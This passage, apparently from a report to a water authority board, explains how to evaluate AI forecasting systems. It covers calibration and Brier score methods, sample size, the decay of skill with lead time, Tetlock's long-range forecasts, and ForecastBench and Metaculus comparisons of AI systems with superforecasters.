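If an analyst puts all 100 of C's forecasts into one bin, the average forecast is 0.3 and 30% of the events happen, so C appears perfectly calibrated. At the other extreme, if every forecast has its own bin, the frequency in each bin is 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its maximum possible value, which equals uncertainty, for any forecaster.

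Grouping forecasts into bins also stops the usual three parts from adding up to the Brier score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that the sum needs two more terms for the variation within bins. In the paper's example of Pacific sea surface temperature forecasts, the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score with few bins.

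Analysts often draw the results as a reliability diagram, which plots how often events happened against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams from the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey when they used 9, 10 and 11 bins. Equal bins are still common in research on AI forecasters. For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses them to compare models on 965 questions.

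As a remedy, Dimitriadis and colleagues propose using the data to set the bins, assuming that events with higher forecasts should not happen less often. An analyst sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and lists their outcomes, treating each as its own group. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the group above it, the analyst merges the two, continuing until the frequencies never fall. For six forecasts in rising order with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the second, third and fourth merge into a group with a frequency of one third. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1.

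Siegert's comparison of scores then splits the overall score into parts that are never negative and always combine to give the total. The method doesn't require a choice of bins, so a supplier can't pick bins that make its forecasts look better. Free software also draws a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram to show how far a calibrated forecaster's results could fall from it by chance.

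### Small samples and averages across topics

Chance makes calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated. Even if B's probabilities are right, the share of events that happen in each group will rarely match them exactly, and each squared gap adds to B's reliability term. With 100 questions, the expected term is 0.0034 instead of zero. With ten questions it is 0.034, more than three times C's penalty for being wrong.

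*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) proves that no version of the split removes this bias completely, and offers one that reduces it. The correction lowers C's reliability term from 0.010 to 0.0065. It also lowers B's from zero to −0.0035, which is impossible for a squared gap, so users need a further adjustment.

Small samples also make recalibration look more effective than it is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that forecasts score too well if an analyst recalibrates them with a set of outcomes and then scores them on the same outcomes. A supplier that claims to have corrected its system's overconfidence should demonstrate it on questions it did not use for the correction.

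A large sample can still mislead if it combines errors in opposite directions. Suppose a system assigns a 50% probability to each of 25 claims about rainfall and 25 claims about construction deadlines. If 17 of the rainfall claims and 8 of the construction claims come true, the system is perfectly calibrated overall. But only 32% of its construction claims came true, which matters more to a board that is about to build a reservoir.

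Gneiting and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, devised by Hamill. A chief forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One always forecasts too high, one always forecasts too low, and one gives ranges that are too wide. Every forecast has a systematic error, yet the 90% ranges cover 89.5% of outcomes.

AI forecasts show signs of uneven calibration. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, most models' ranges covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Some of that drop could occur even with a calibrated system, because sorting questions by their answers groups the surprisingly large outcomes together. Sorting by topic, or by anything else known at the time of the forecast, avoids this problem but leaves fewer outcomes in each group.

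### How many outcomes a test of calibration needs

Suppose a system gives many possible shortages a 10% chance, and they really happen 20% of the time. The board wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated system only 5% of the time and catches this error 80% of the time. The approximate number of independent outcomes it needs is:

n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − p)]²

In the formula, p is the stated probability and q is the true rate. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the formula gives (0.924 ÷ 0.1)², or about 85.

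| Stated probability | True rate | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 85 |
| 10% | 15% | 315 |
| 60% | 50% | 190 |
| 60% | 40% | 47 |

Passing a smaller test is only weak evidence of a system's reliability. With 20 outcomes, the board could reject the forecasts at the 5% significance level only if five or more shortages happened. Even if the true rate were 20%, fewer than five would happen 63% of the time.

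These figures assume that outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of pooled water plans aren't. For example, the system might give a 10% chance of failure to each of 85 water authorities' ten-year plans, all covering the same decade. Suppose four decades in five have ordinary weather and 10% of plans fail, while one in five has a long drought and 60% fail. The true failure rate is then 20% (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60), twice what the system forecast.

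If the decade is ordinary, about 10% of the plans fail and the system looks perfectly calibrated. In about four out of five cases, the board would reach the wrong conclusion, and adding more authorities wouldn't help.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of outcomes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. In the drought example ρ is 0.25, so the 85 plans are equivalent to about four independent ones. Adding more plans can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which here is four. Even if the correlation were 0.01, the board would need about 560 plans to get the equivalent of 85 independent ones.

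Repeating the forecast every year doesn't solve the problem either, because the forecast periods overlap. Ten-year forecasts made in 2010 and 2011 share nine years, and a recession in 2015 could spoil both. Gneiting and colleagues note that even ideal forecasts made k steps ahead can have related errors when they are up to k − 1 steps apart. For one authority, 85 non-overlapping ten-year periods would take 850 years. Forecasts for other countries and subjects would supply outcomes faster, to the extent that droughts, recessions and wars don't affect them all at once.

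A large number of outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee much independent evidence. Stephenson and colleagues had 4,928 outcomes, but they came from 56 neighbouring points in the ocean on only 88 dates. The uncertainty bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues would be too narrow for outcomes like these, because they assume independent or interchangeable cases. Asking several AI models the same questions adds no outcomes, and the models tend to make similar mistakes. On the newer questions in the test by Li and colleagues, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62, and 0.75 among the four Claude models.

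The board should ask the supplier how many questions its record covers, and how many separate periods and shocks. Questions that settle within a month can quickly supply 85 nearly independent outcomes, but they test calibration only a month ahead, and the plan runs for fourteen years.

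## Measuring how forecasting skill falls with lead time

Knowing how quickly the system's skill falls as lead time grows would make a large record of one-month forecasts more useful to the board. An analyst can plot this curve, but the board wants to know the skill at fourteen years, and nearly all records stop well short of that. Even the early part of the curve is easy to get wrong.

### Drawing the curve

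The cleanest design keeps the questions the same and varies only the date of the forecast. For example, the system might forecast in 2026, 2028 and 2029 whether average water demand in 2030 will exceed 450 million litres a day. Differences in scores between lead times then can't come from some questions being easier than others. But this takes four years, and the AI supplier will probably have replaced the model by 2029. Reconstructing forecasts of past events is faster but has other problems.

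A quicker method is to ask on a single day about the same quantity at several future dates, such as demand in 2027, 2029 and 2036. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, does this with eight lead times. Because the outcomes differ between lead times, and the difficulty may too, the analyst has to recompute the baseline for each one.

Three common baselines are the base rate, no change from the latest value, and a continuation of the recent trend. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In an invented example, demand rises by an average of 2 million litres a day each year, and the yearly changes are independent with a standard deviation of 5 million. After h years, the expected squared error, in units of (million litres a day)², is 25h + 4h² for a no-change forecast and 25h for a forecast that extends the trend.

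| Lead time | System's squared error | No-change error | Trend error | Skill against no change | Skill against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22 | 29 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 10 years | 240 | 650 | 250 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

A system that has learned only that demand rises, which is obvious from a chart, will seem to get much better with lead time if it is compared with a forecast of no change. The analyst should use the strongest simple baseline at each lead time, choose it before seeing the scores, and calculate it only from data available when the system made its forecast.

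A question about whether a shortage will occur by a deadline can settle early only if the shortage occurs. If the analyst groups questions by when they settled, a ten-year question that settled after two years will go in the two-year group. That group will then contain too many shortages and the ten-year group too few. Sorting the questions by their original deadline avoids this.

### The weather as a model case

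Weather services can measure how skill falls with lead time better than anyone else because they forecast the same places every day at every lead time. For day-to-day weather, skill approaches zero within weeks. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that tiny errors in the starting data disrupt a whole simulation in that time.

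The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in the 1960s that weather can be forecast only about two weeks ahead. In a simplified example where errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once they reach 100 times their starting size, the forecast lasts about 13 days (2 × log₂ 100), and halving the starting errors adds only two days. Lorenz also argued that errors at smaller scales grow faster, so each further halving adds less than the one before. If the gains were two days, then one day, then half a day and so on, even perfect measurements would add no more than four days in total.

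Better satellites, computers and models have extended useful forecasts by roughly one day per decade. AI weather models are now used at similar lead times. The corrected ranges mentioned earlier had close to the right coverage out to 15 days, but coverage doesn't measure how much skill remained.

Forecasts of seasonal averages can keep some skill for months after forecasts of single days have lost theirs. For example, the temperature on a summer day might combine a slow, season-long shift with a variance of 1 and passing weather with a variance of 16. By watching the ocean, which warms and cools slowly, a forecaster can predict half the variance of the slow shift. That is 0.5 of the total variance of 17 for a single day, a skill of 3%. Averaging over a season with 16 independent spells of weather cuts the variance from passing weather to 1, so the same forecaster can predict 0.5 of a total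 of 2, a skill of 25%. Real gains can be smaller. In Siegert's example of European summers, a rule based on the previous summer's temperature accounted for nearly half of the apparent gain.

Average demand in the late 2030s resembles a seasonal average, since population and the state of the pipes change slowly. The board's main question, whether a shortage will happen before the end of 2040, is less like a seasonal average, because a single severe drought could cause a shortage and averaging doesn't help anyone foresee it. Answering the question at least doesn't require predicting exactly when the drought will come.

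### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting websites hold tens of thousands of settled forecasts, but plotting their scores by lead time can mislead because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and distant future. Questions about next month may be about markets and elections, while questions about five years ahead may be about population or whether some unlikely disaster will happen.

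Suppose a system answers hard and easy questions with the skill shown here. The baseline score is the same for every question, so skill can be averaged directly.

| | Skill at one month | Skill at five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Easy questions | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All questions | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Skill falls with lead time for both hard and easy questions. But 90% of the one-month questions are hard and 90% of the five-year questions are easy, so overall skill appears to more than double from one month to five years, an example of Simpson's paradox.

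In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav looked for a decline in forecasting skill with lead time in about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record and score predictions. The Metaculus forecasts combined the community's predictions, while those from PredictionBook were individual.

Across all forecasts, lead time had almost no relationship with the Brier score. The correlation was 0.02 on Metaculus (slightly worse scores at longer lead times) and −0.02 on PredictionBook (slightly better scores). When niplav compared whole questions by how long they took to settle, slower questions had slightly better scores on PredictionBook (a correlation of −0.05), and there was no detectable difference across 557 questions on Metaculus.

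Only the comparison within questions showed the expected result on both sites, with earlier forecasts scoring worse on average than later forecasts on the same question. The average slopes imply Brier scores above 1 after about a year, which is impossible, so they are good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

According to niplav, Charles Dillon also found in 2021 that predictions with longer lead times were more accurate. This was probably not because experienced forecasters made more of the long-range predictions. A board that saw only such a pooled result might trust a fourteen-year forecast more than a one-year forecast.

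Some things are easier to predict at longer lead times. niplav points out that a double pendulum swings chaotically at first but will be hanging still an hour later. Anyone can make the one-hour forecast, though, so a forecaster would get no credit for it if skill were measured against a sensible baseline.

These websites also have few forecasts at long lead times. Half the forecasts in niplav's data were for less than about four months ahead, and fewer than a quarter were for more than a year. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions where a Brier score could be calculated for the forecast five years before the question settled.

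### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected one of the few scored sets of forecasts covering more than ten years. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods. The last questions were settled in 2022.

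Tetlock and colleagues counted 15 of the participants as proliferation specialists and nine as border specialists, based on how the participants described their own work. The table gives average Brier scores and the scores of two simple baselines.

| Subject and lead time | Share that happened | Base rate | No change | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
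| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Raw scores worsened with lead time on both subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues estimate that they worsened 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation. Much of this was because changes were more common over longer periods, which made the outcomes more uncertain. Between lead times of 5 and 25 years, the border forecasters' score worsened by 0.09, and the base-rate forecast's score worsened by 0.08.

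The border forecasters' skill, measured against the base rate, was about 0.33 at 5 years, 0.36 at 10 years and 0.12 at 25 years. The proliferation specialists' skill was about 0.67 at 10 years and 0.50 at 25 years, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 for the others. These figures are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places. The base rate is a demanding baseline because it is the rate that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Measured against a forecast of no change, the border forecasters' skill at 25 years would be about 0.35.

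The proliferation specialists' advantage came almost entirely from resolution. Averaged over the three lead times, resolution was 0.046 for the specialists and 0.023 for the others, while reliability was 0.002 and 0.003. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the average 25-year forecasts by country. The specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India probabilities of 71% to 75%, while the others gave them 51% to 54%. All three became declared nuclear powers. The specialists also gave Iraq a lower probability than the others did (37% against 49%), although they gave Iran a 52% chance.

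This is evidence of skill at 25 years, but it comes from very few events. The 25-year base rate of 12% comes from five successes in 42 questions, one for India and two each for Pakistan and North Korea. At five years there was only one success, Pakistan's tests in 1998, so we can learn almost nothing from the five-year proliferation scores about how skill changes with lead time. Some countries, including Russia, Serbia and Ethiopia, were also involved in more than one of the border changes.

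The researchers chose subjects that change slowly so that forecasters would have a fair chance. They name other weaknesses: participants had about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The results suggest that long-range skill is possible on some slow-moving subjects. It is unknown how common that skill is or whether an AI system would have it.

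### What ranking accuracy leaves out

The follow-up article also measures how well the forecasters ranked events, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
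|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and others | 0.86 | 0.75 |

By this measure, the proliferation specialists' skill barely fell over twenty years. But the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Forecasters B and C in the earlier example ranked the events in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.74, although C was overconfident.

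Tetlock's data show a mild case of this. The specialists' 25-year proliferation forecasts were on average 4 percentage points too high, when only 12% of the events happened. Their 10-year forecasts were about 1 point too low. The AUC does not measure errors of this kind, and the reliability figure of 0.002 can also hide them because it pools all three lead times.

An accurate ranking could help a board choose the best of ten supply plans. But if the board is deciding whether to spend £900 million on one plan, it needs to know whether outcomes forecast at 60% happen about 60% of the time, so it should ask for reliability at each lead time as well as the AUC.

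The follow-up also gives the example of a government that acts whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reaches 30%. It would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the cases where nothing happened. However, the 82% hit rate is based on only one event, Pakistan's tests. Eleven specialists gave five-year forecasts on it, so 82% must mean that nine of them were at or above the threshold.

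### Results from forecasts made in 2022

Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* tournament, which opened in October 2022, has almost the right design for plotting skill against lead time. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the values of 30 measures of human progress, such as carbon dioxide emissions and child mortality, for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Using the same measures at every lead time removes much of the problem of comparing different questions.

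Data for 2023 and for much of 2025 should now exist, but Metaculus doesn't appear to have published scores that compare the two. Even if it did, the comparison would only cover lead times of up to three years. Metaculus offered prize money for accuracy at one and three years, but only for insightful comments at 10, 30 and 100 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports results from another 2022 tournament, covering 169 people and 38 questions that settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall, so their near-term scores gave little reason to prefer either group's views on more distant risks.

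Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores AI models achieved on three benchmarks, while the superforecasters had given only 9%, 7% and 20%. One unexpectedly fast trend made several forecasts less accurate at once, so a three-year point on a lead-time curve may partly reflect what happened in those particular years.

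### Extending the curve beyond the data

Suppose the supplier has done everything properly and finds a skill of 0.30 at 180 days and 0.24 at 365 days. The board wants the figure for ten or fourteen years. Many curves pass through both points. One is an exponential, in which skill falls by the same fraction in every equal period:

Skill = 0.30 × e^(−0.00121 × (t − 180))

Here t is the lead time in days, and skill halves about every 575 days. In a power law, skill falls by the same fraction each time the lead time doubles:

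Skill = 0.24 × (t ÷ 365)^(−0.316)

A straight line through the two points would reach zero after about three years. A fourth curve could level off at 0.18, if part of the system's skill came from slow trends that it could still predict decades ahead.

| Curve | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to zero | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
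| Power law | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Levelling off at 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The power law and the exponential both fit the supplier's data perfectly, but at ten years the power law gives about 25 times as much skill. Waiting one more year would help rule out the straight line, but the power law and the levelling curve would still be almost identical. Measurement errors make the problem worse. If the true one-year skill were 0.27 instead of 0.24, the exponential would give 0.04 at ten years and the power law 0.19.

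Real data have the same problem. niplav fitted two kinds of curve to the Metaculus forecasts and calculated the lead time at which the expected Brier score would reach 0.24, almost as bad as always answering 50%. One curve gave 3.6 years and the other 75 days. For PredictionBook, the curves gave 18 years and less than a day. The curves that gave the longer times fitted slightly better, but not by nearly enough to justify trusting the 18-year figure.

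Tetlock and colleagues extended their curves to 50 and 100 years. They projected that border forecasts would become no better than always answering 50% just after year 50, and that proliferation specialists' forecasts would still be better after a century. Always answering 50% is a weak standard for rare events, because it gets a Brier score of 0.25 when answering with the base rate gets 0.17 or less. The type of curve they chose also tends towards a Brier score of 1 at very long lead times, which is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. Forecasters who knew less and less as lead times grew would be more likely to drift towards the base rate.

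A one-year curve is still useful to the board. If questions of the same kind get harder as lead time grows, a system's skill at ten years will be no higher than its skill at one year. The board would then need a special reason to trust a system at ten years if it had no skill at one. Such reasons exist. Tetlock and colleagues mention work by the political scientist Daniel Treisman in which the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict over long periods than short ones. A supplier who relies on an exception like this should identify the slow process behind it and show that the system predicts that process better than a trend line does.

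The board can also use the curves to check how far a distant forecast should be from the base rate. For calibrated forecasts, skill equals their variance divided by b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. With a base rate of 55%, the power law's skill of 0.10 at fourteen years implies that forecasts typically lie about 16 percentage points from the base rate. The exponential curve's skill of 0.001 implies a typical distance of between 1 and 2 points. A forecast of 60%, 5 points above the base rate, is therefore unremarkable if the power law is right, but probably too far from the base rate if the exponential is right.

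## What the records of AI forecasters show so far

The supplier's skill figures at 180 and 365 days are hypothetical, but a real supplier could calculate such figures from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters that began in July 2024. ForecastBench has no outcomes yet for forecasts made more than 365 days ahead.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that includes only questions about the future, so no AI system can have learned the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test and releases a new round of questions every two weeks.

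Half the questions are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each forecaster gives one probability per question. In the 2024 results, a forecast on an unsettled market question was provisionally scored by how close it was to the site's latest crowd forecast. A good provisional score on the Mars question would therefore show agreement with the crowd, not accuracy.

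The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given month than its recent average. Forecasters answer each dataset question at eight lead times. The first round's forecasts were due on 21 July 2024, which gives these dates for the first outcomes:

| Lead time | First outcomes |
|---|---|
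| 7 days | 28 July 2024 |
| 30 days | 20 August 2024 |
| 90 days | 19 October 2024 |
| 180 days | 17 January 2025 |
| 365 days | 21 July 2025 |
| 1,095 days (3 years) | 21 July 2027 |
| 1,825 days (5 years) | 20 July 2029 |
| 3,650 days (10 years) | 19 July 2034 |

In December 2026 the longest lead time with any outcomes is one year, and only systems that took part before December 2025 have them.

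The institute doesn't appear to have published real-world scores broken down by lead time. The main results in Karger and colleagues' paper combine forecasts with lead times from 7 to 180 days. But the forecasts and outcomes are public, so the board's analyst could plot those scores by lead time, up to one year.

In published results for the Freeciv games that Lee and colleagues use, the models' average Brier score was 0.205 for questions about 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for questions about 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the average model did worse than that at the longest lead time. Nobody knows how many real years 210 turns correspond to.

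### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions from the first round over nine days. Their median forecast scored 0.096, where lower is better, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Bastani and colleagues found a smaller gap in October 2025 and projected that AI models would close it around November 2026.

The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters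 on market questions.

The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy. They don't prove it, especially since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled by August 2026.

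The institute's main caveat is that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the newest AI systems have answered different questions from the superforecasters. For dataset questions, it compares the two groups indirectly, through AI models that took part in between. For example, if model A scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on their questions, and model B later scored 0.04 better than model A on newer ones, model B's estimated lead over the superforecasters is 0.01. If each of the two gaps has an independent standard error of 0.01, that estimate has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the lead, and each additional model in the chain of comparisons adds more error.

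Parity also applies to very short lead times. Cassi's top entry is named Cassi-2026-05-10, and 10 May 2026 fits the two-week schedule of rounds. If the system made its first forecasts that day, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have come due by the time the institute announced parity on 16 July.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. By early December it did not appear to have published any results.

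### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the dispute, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with a single group of people from 2024. This is correct, and the institute had conceded it. Good Judgment also objects that these people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine days the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and discuss them.

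Its criticism of the questions matters more to the water authority, because the board, like Good Judgment's clients, asks about new situations with little data. The institute treats market questions as a test of judgement about unusual events, but its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that developers now know exactly where the dataset questions come from and can train their systems for them.

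Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, forecasters can see the market price as of about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was given, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s in percentage terms. The cut happened, but the superforecasters scored only slightly better than the market, because a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0, compared with 0.0064 for a forecast of 92%.

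### Do forecasters improve on the market price?

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries, including the superforecasters' median, with that of market prices. Each entry had at least 50 settled market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

The correction matters because some entries will beat the market by luck. Dominus counts 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market before the correction. If all 90 had been exactly as good as the market, about two would have looked significantly better by chance. The two that did were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve separate attention because other people had singled them out beforehand. On the superforecasters' 57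 questions, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill of 17% against the market. Both entries may therefore have added information beyond the market price, but the evidence is weak.

Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the scores use the price from the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so a forecaster could improve on the price it saw and still fail the test. In a simpler count without significance tests, 69 of 273 leaderboard entries scored better than they would have by copying the earlier price.

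The board should pay more attention to what happens when an AI model has no price to look at. The institute runs its own simple models with and without the price. Converted from the leaderboard's index to Brier scores, Dominus's figures are:

| Forecast | Typical Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Model without the market price | 0.235 |
| Model with the market price | 0.102 |
| Copy of the market price | 0.085 |

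Without the market price, these models did barely better than a forecast of 50% on every question. They also had no access to news, so a system that can search would probably do better. But there is no market on whether the authority will run short of water by 2040, so a score that depends on market prices would greatly overstate how informative the system's forecast would be to the board.

Scores from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' published index, on which higher is better, fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The newer questions in the pool were harder, which lowered scores overall. A supplier that compared its April score with the superforecasters' August score would look better than it was.

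### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. Developers enter bots in a tournament every four months, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a bot team, which in the two 2026 seasons consisted of the ten best bots.

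| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(the bots' probability for what happened ÷ the professionals' probability for it), so zero means a tie. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%. A score of −1.25 means the bots' probability was typically about 1% lower. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247 in spring, two-sided p = 0.935 in summer).

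The spring tournament opened in early January and its questions settled by the end of May, so every forecast was made less than five months before its outcome was known. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The summer tournament followed the same four-month cycle.

Only the best bots nearly tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

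Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters when predicting events up to a few months ahead. The results are not direct evidence of how accurate AI forecasts for 2040 would be.

### From near-term accuracy to distant questions

Nobody can yet check whether AI systems that forecast well over months also forecast well over ten years. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some indirect evidence about human forecasters. Its 172 questions included some about the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants who were more accurate on these held different views on the distant risks.

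The correlations between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't show that near-term skill is useless for distant questions, because nobody knows whose estimates for 2100 are right. Forecasters who are accurate in the near term could still be better on average at long range, even if they disagree widely with one another. But if two AI systems had equally good records at three months and put the water plan's chances at 40% and 80%, those records would not help the board choose between the two estimates.

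The tournament also shows that simple baselines can be hard to beat. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat the trend. The questions favoured these baselines because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Water demand also changes slowly, so a supplier whose system matches superforecasters still has to show that it beats a trend line.

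The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The results should show whether the people who forecast well three years ahead also forecast well eight years ahead.

### Repeated errors about AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

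Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects later cases. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

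AI forecasters made the same mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. They were forecasting a few months ahead, well within the range where AI systems have their best records.

Todd blames his errors partly on uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Some of the experts Alexander mentions doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. Because the misses largely share one cause, they are weaker evidence of poor method than independent misses would be.

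The board can't fix this by assuming that technology always arrives sooner than forecasters expect, because the same 2022 participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

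If the water plan depends on how much cooling water data centres will need in the 2030s, the board should ask separately for the system's record of forecasting AI progress and test the plan against much faster and much slower growth.

### Systems that disappear before their forecasts settle

GPT-5 first took part in ForecastBench on 31 August 2025, so its first one-year forecasts came due on 31 August 2026, little more than three months before OpenAI is scheduled to shut it down. Its first three-year forecasts settle in August 2028, after the shutdown, and no model replaced at that pace can have a ten-year record while it is still on sale.

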